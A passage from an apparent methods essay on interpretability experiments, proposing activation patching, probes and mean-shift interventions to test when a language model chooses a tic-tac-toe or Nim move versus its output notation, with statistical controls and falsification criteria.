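Adding the columns for "e" and "5" gives the share of runs with the donor's square, which reaches 69 percent at layer 16. Adding "3" and "5" gives the share with the donor's notation, which is 4 percent at layer 16 and passes 50 percent between layers 24 and 28. In this invented model, the square would be in place by a depth of 0.5 and the notation only after 0.75.

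Counting the answers of individual runs is better than averaging token scores over many pairs, because an average in which "c" and "5" both score fairly high could come from a model that switches directly from one to the other at a different layer for each pair. The answer "e" can't arise from averaging in this way. It could still be an accident, so its rate should be compared with the rates of the recipient's other legal letters, "f", "g" and "i".

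The experimenter should also swap the notations, with letters in the donor and digits in the recipient, because a model that simply prefers digits would produce "3" and "5" too often in one direction and too rarely in the other.

### If the notation arrives first

The sequence "c", "3", "5" would not by itself refute the idea that late layers settle the format. Dumas and colleagues found the equivalent sequence in Llama 2 7B and still concluded that the last layers turn the concept into a word.

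An instruction to write digits can reach the colon long before the model applies it, as the required language can in translation. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* similarly describes the state at the last token as a function that the model then applies to the subject of the question. In the game, the state at depth 0.4 might represent only "answer with a digit", while the state at 0.6 might represent both that instruction and the centre square, but separately. A full patch at 0.6 would then carry both and produce "5", even though the model hadn't yet formed the token "5".

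A narrower intervention could change the square and leave the instruction alone. It adapts the shift between averages in *The Shape of Wisdom*. Let $m_5$ be the average state at the colon over many digit prompts where 5 is the best square, and $m_3$ the same for square 3. The experimenter adds the difference to the recipient's state, which comes from a letter prompt:

$$h'=h+(m_5-m_3)$$

Suppose the state at this layer is roughly a sum of a part for the square, a part for the notation and a remainder that averages out. Both averages come from digit prompts, so subtracting one from the other cancels the notation part and leaves only the difference between the squares. If the later layers use the same code for squares in both notations, the model should switch from "c" to "e".

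Closer to the output, the same shift should stop working on letter prompts. Once the state contains the finished token, adding the difference between the averages raises "5" relative to "3", which doesn't help "e" against "c". A shift built from letter prompts should keep working up to the last layer. The hypothesis therefore predicts that both shifts work on letter prompts in some middle layers, and that only the one built from letter prompts works in late layers. If the model instead decides the move and its format together in late layers, the shift built from digit prompts should never work on letter prompts.

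Averaging the shift over both notations, as Dumas and colleagues averaged over languages, would weaken this test. Half of the shift would come from letter prompts, so near the output it would contain the difference between the tokens "e" and "c" and could succeed there without any shared representation of the square.

The shift needs its own controls. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, random shifts of equal length at depth 0.9 changed 14 to 34 percent of replies, so a changed move alone wouldn't show that the shift worked as intended. Shifts towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82 to 95 percent of cases. In the game, a shift towards square 6 should also make the model play 6, even though it is a bad move.

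### A square, a reason or a place in the list

Even "e" has more than one explanation, because the copied state might contain only a premise, such as O having two pieces in line with the centre.

Boards with different reasons for the same move can separate such a premise from the chosen square. Some moves block a line, while others win by creating two threats at once. For example, if X holds 1 and 6 and O holds 2 and 9, only square 4 wins, because it threatens both 5 and 7. No line on this board already has two pieces and a gap at 4. An experimenter could average the states from boards of this kind and apply the resulting shift to boards where X has to block. If the answer still moves to the intended square, a feature such as "O threatens this square" can't explain it.

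The order of the names is another problem, because the centre is the fifth square, "5" is the fifth digit and "e" is the fifth letter. The patch may therefore transfer "the fifth name" rather than the centre. Wong and colleagues found that the effect of list order differs between models. When they shuffled the labels of multiple-choice options, the arrangement of the states at the labels changed substantially in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama-3.2-3B it depended more on the options' order in the list.

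Lettering the recipient's squares from the bottom right would test whether the patch transfers a square on the board or a position in the list of labels. If the donor's best square is the top right, its digit is "3". The recipient should then output "g" if the patch transfers the square and "c" if it transfers the third position in the list. The centre square can't distinguish the two because it is fifth in both orders.

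Another variant uses recipients on which the donor's best square is occupied. If the model still names that square, the later layers are converting the patched choice into the output format without checking it against the board. If the model picks another square, those layers can still reject a move, so they do more than formatting.

### Testing for a coarse answer

Tic-tac-toe has natural groups of squares: four corners, four edges and the centre. An experimenter can train a linear probe to predict the best square at each layer, then count how often its prediction is in the right group. Chance alone favours the groups, and the size of this effect is easy to work out. Nine squares form 36 pairs. A division into groups of four, four and one puts $6+6=12$ of these pairs in the same group, so two different squares share a group one third of the time on average. Suppose the probe finds the exact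 square 30 percent of the time, its mistakes are spread evenly over the other eight squares, and every square is the best move equally often. Its group accuracy is then

$$0.30+0.70\times\tfrac13\approx 53\%$$

This 53 percent is well above the 41 percent that blind guessing would give, but the probe has no special information about corners. Any other division of the squares into groups of the same sizes also gives 53 percent, even a meaningless one that groups squares 1, 2, 6 and 7.

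The right comparison is therefore with random groupings of equal size. There are

$$9\times\frac{1}{2}\binom{8}{4}=315$$

ways to divide the board into groups of four, four and one, so a computer can try them all. If the model really has a corner stage, the true grouping should stand out. Suppose a state contains "a corner" but nothing about which one, and the probe picks among the four corners at random. It will be right about the exact square 25 percent of the time and about the true group 100 percent of the time. Averaged over all 315 groupings, its score will be only

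$$0.25+0.75\times\tfrac13=50\%$$

The mix of free squares can distort the comparison. If three corners and one edge are free, a state that only excludes occupied squares already favours corners. The boards should therefore have at least two free corners and two free edges, and each of the nine squares should be the best move equally often. Otherwise, a model that tends to pick corners regardless of the board could appear to be responding to it.

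The model may also group the squares by something other than corners and edges. It could first choose a row, in which case the grouping by rows should be compared with the 280 ways of dividing nine squares into three groups of three. To look for unanticipated groups, an experimenter could examine which squares the probe confuses on half of the boards and test the resulting groups on the other half.

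A patch can test whether such a group affects the model's choice of move. For example, the donor's best move could be the bottom-left corner and the recipient's an edge square, with several corners free. If the donor's state contains only "a corner" at some layer, the patched recipient should switch to a corner, but not reliably to the bottom-left one. If the recipient always switches to the bottom left, the state contained the exact square.

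To check that the method can detect a coarse stage at all, the experimenter could also take a probe's predictions from a late layer, where they are nearly always right, and replace each with a random square from the same group. The comparison should then pick out the corners and edges. If it doesn't, there are too few boards for a negative result to mean much.

### Controls

Patches from random donors test whether the effect depends on which board the patch comes from. The random board should have its own best square, such as 7, which must also be free on the recipient. The experimenter then counts separately how often the patched model plays the random donor's square and how often it plays the original donor's. If the state contains a choice, the model should play the random donor's square. In the usual control, a patch from a donor with the same answer as the recipient should leave "c"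 unchanged.

As a control for the probes, Nagar and Tan shuffled the labels 999 times for each comparison. The highest AUC from any shuffle was 0.61, so even the weak score for strategic situations, 0.65 with the probe used in this control, was better than chance.

Rotated and mirrored boards can let a probe memorise in a less obvious way. Most boards belong to a set of eight such versions. If a random 80 percent of all boards goes into training, a given test board has none of its seven relatives there only about once in

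$$\frac{1}{0.2^7}\approx 78{,}000$$

cases, as Nagar and Tan point out. Each set should therefore go entirely into training or entirely into testing. The eight versions aren't interchangeable for the model, though. On related boards with one best move each, Nagar and Tan's best model chose matching squares only about 60 percent of the time. A pair that works in one orientation may therefore fail in another, and the experimenter has to check that the model solves each version.

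The chance level depends on how many moves are legal. With a single best move, random legal play finds it 20 percent of the time if five squares are free and 50 percent if two are. Nagar and Tan's best model got 83 percent on boards with at most two legal moves, only 7 points above their chance level of 76 percent (some of those boards have several best moves). Results should therefore be reported separately for each number of free squares.

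Patches at other positions are needed because an unchanged output after a patch means that the relevant information was somewhere else, as *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, explains. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, for example, adding a learned prefix to a logic problem changed a model's answers. At layer 35 of 40, restoring the original states of all the prompt tokens removed 80 percent of the change in the answer scores, but restoring the answer token alone removed 5 percent.

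In the game, an experimenter could replace the states of the board tokens from a given layer onwards. These states don't depend on the notation, so a successful patch should give "e". The patch will stop working if it starts after the later tokens have received the information they use from the board tokens. Patching the full stop after "X to move", the sentence about the names, and the words "Best square" in the same way could show where the choice is represented next.

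Replacing the states at every position at once gives results that are harder to interpret. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, patching the answer position in a late layer shifted the output in the expected direction, but patching all positions could shift it the opposite way. A control patch at layer 1 had almost no effect, so swapping states did not by itself cause the result.

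The lens curves should come from at least the logit lens and one trained lens. If the curves' onsets differ by ten layers, the experiment hasn't located the onset, even if each curve is smooth.

### Models that write out their reasoning

If the model writes "X should play in the centre" before its answer, a crossed patch at the final colon may test only formatting. The patch might give a clear sequence of "c", "e", "5" even if the model had chosen the centre in the last layer of an earlier forward pass.

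To test whether this has happened, the experimenter replaces "centre" with "top right" in the written reasoning, keeps the board the same and lets the model answer. If the answer follows the edit, the final pass takes the move from the text. If it doesn't, the model still gets the move from the board or from earlier internal states.

Searching the reasoning for the first mention of the right move would be less reliable. On one board, the reasoning from Nagar and Tan's model mentioned the centre and described a diagonal win that wasn't available. The model's answer, 5, did win, but along the middle row.

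If a model can't play without reasoning, an experimenter can patch it before it writes its first word and let it generate the rest. This tests whether an early choice affects the final move, but the model can reconsider the board many times as it writes, so an unchanged answer would be weak evidence about how the layers' roles differ within any single pass.

### A second game

A one-pile version of Nim would test whether the result is specific to tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns removing 1 to 7 counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of 8, so with $n$ counters the best move is to take the remainder of $n$ divided by 8. If the remainder is 0, no move wins.

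The best move is to take 5 from a pile of 29 counters and 3 from a pile of 19. If the first prompt asks for a digit and the second for a letter from a to g, the crossed patch has the same four possible answers as before: "c", "e", "3" and "5". All seven moves are legal when the pile has at least seven counters, so chance accuracy is always one in seven, and no board description can reveal which moves are free.

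The limit of 7 matters because if players could take up to 9 counters, a model could answer by copying a digit from the prompt. The best move would be the remainder after dividing the pile size by 10, which is its last digit.

Nim also has a natural coarse answer, which is whether the best move is odd or even. The best move is odd exactly when the pile is odd, so a model could settle on "an odd number" long before it computes the remainder. A fair test compares this odd/even split with all 35 ways of dividing the seven moves into groups of four and three.

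The drawback of Nim is that its moves are already numbers. The content "take five" may be closer to the token "5" than to "e", just as the concept of a flower may be closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. The two directions of the crossed patch would therefore likely give different results. Tic-tac-toe has less of this problem because a move is a place on the board, which can have any name.

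### Results that would count against each claim

The thresholds should be fixed in advance. For example, mid-depth could mean a depth of at most 0.6, and a patch could count as working if it produces the stated answer in at least half of the pairs. With 200 independent pairs, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

1. The claim that the content is at the answer position by mid-depth would be hard to defend if probes for the best square stayed near chance up to a depth of 0.6 and then succeeded with the same amount of training data. Patches of the board tokens should also still change the move when they start after that depth. If the move were readable early at another token, the claim would fail for the colon, but the model could still have chosen early.
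2. The claim that a coarse answer comes first would lose its support if corners, edges and the centre never did better than the random groupings, provided that the method could detect an artificial coarse stage. It would also fail if the exact square became readable in the same layer as the group.
3. The claim that late layers change only the form would be false if they regularly replaced one square with another in both notations. For example, patches at depth 0.6 might transfer square 6 from donors that themselves go on to answer "9" or "i". The claim would also fail if shifts built from digit prompts never worked on letter prompts, while shifts built from letter prompts already worked at mid-depth. The content would then depend on the notation from the start, leaving no separate step in which to add it.
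4. The claim that later layers use the mid-depth content would be in trouble if the best square was readable in both notations at mid-depth but changing it had no effect. The experimenter would have to change it at every token where a probe can find it, since an untouched copy could keep the answer the same. The same kind of shift should work in a later layer, to rule out a shift that is simply too weak.

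Several other results would settle nothing:

- A middle layer in which no lens or probe can read the move may contain it in a code that these methods miss.
- The sequence "c", "3", "5" shows that the notation reached the colon before the move, but not when the model combined them.
- A direct change from "c" to "5" could mean a joint decision, or a move and an instruction that arrive at the colon in the same layer and stay separate until later. The shifts between averages would have to distinguish these.
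- If many patched runs give illegal moves or unrelated words, the patch has probably damaged the computation, and the remaining answers are a biased sample.
- If the model solves too few boards, its middle layers may have no right move to find.
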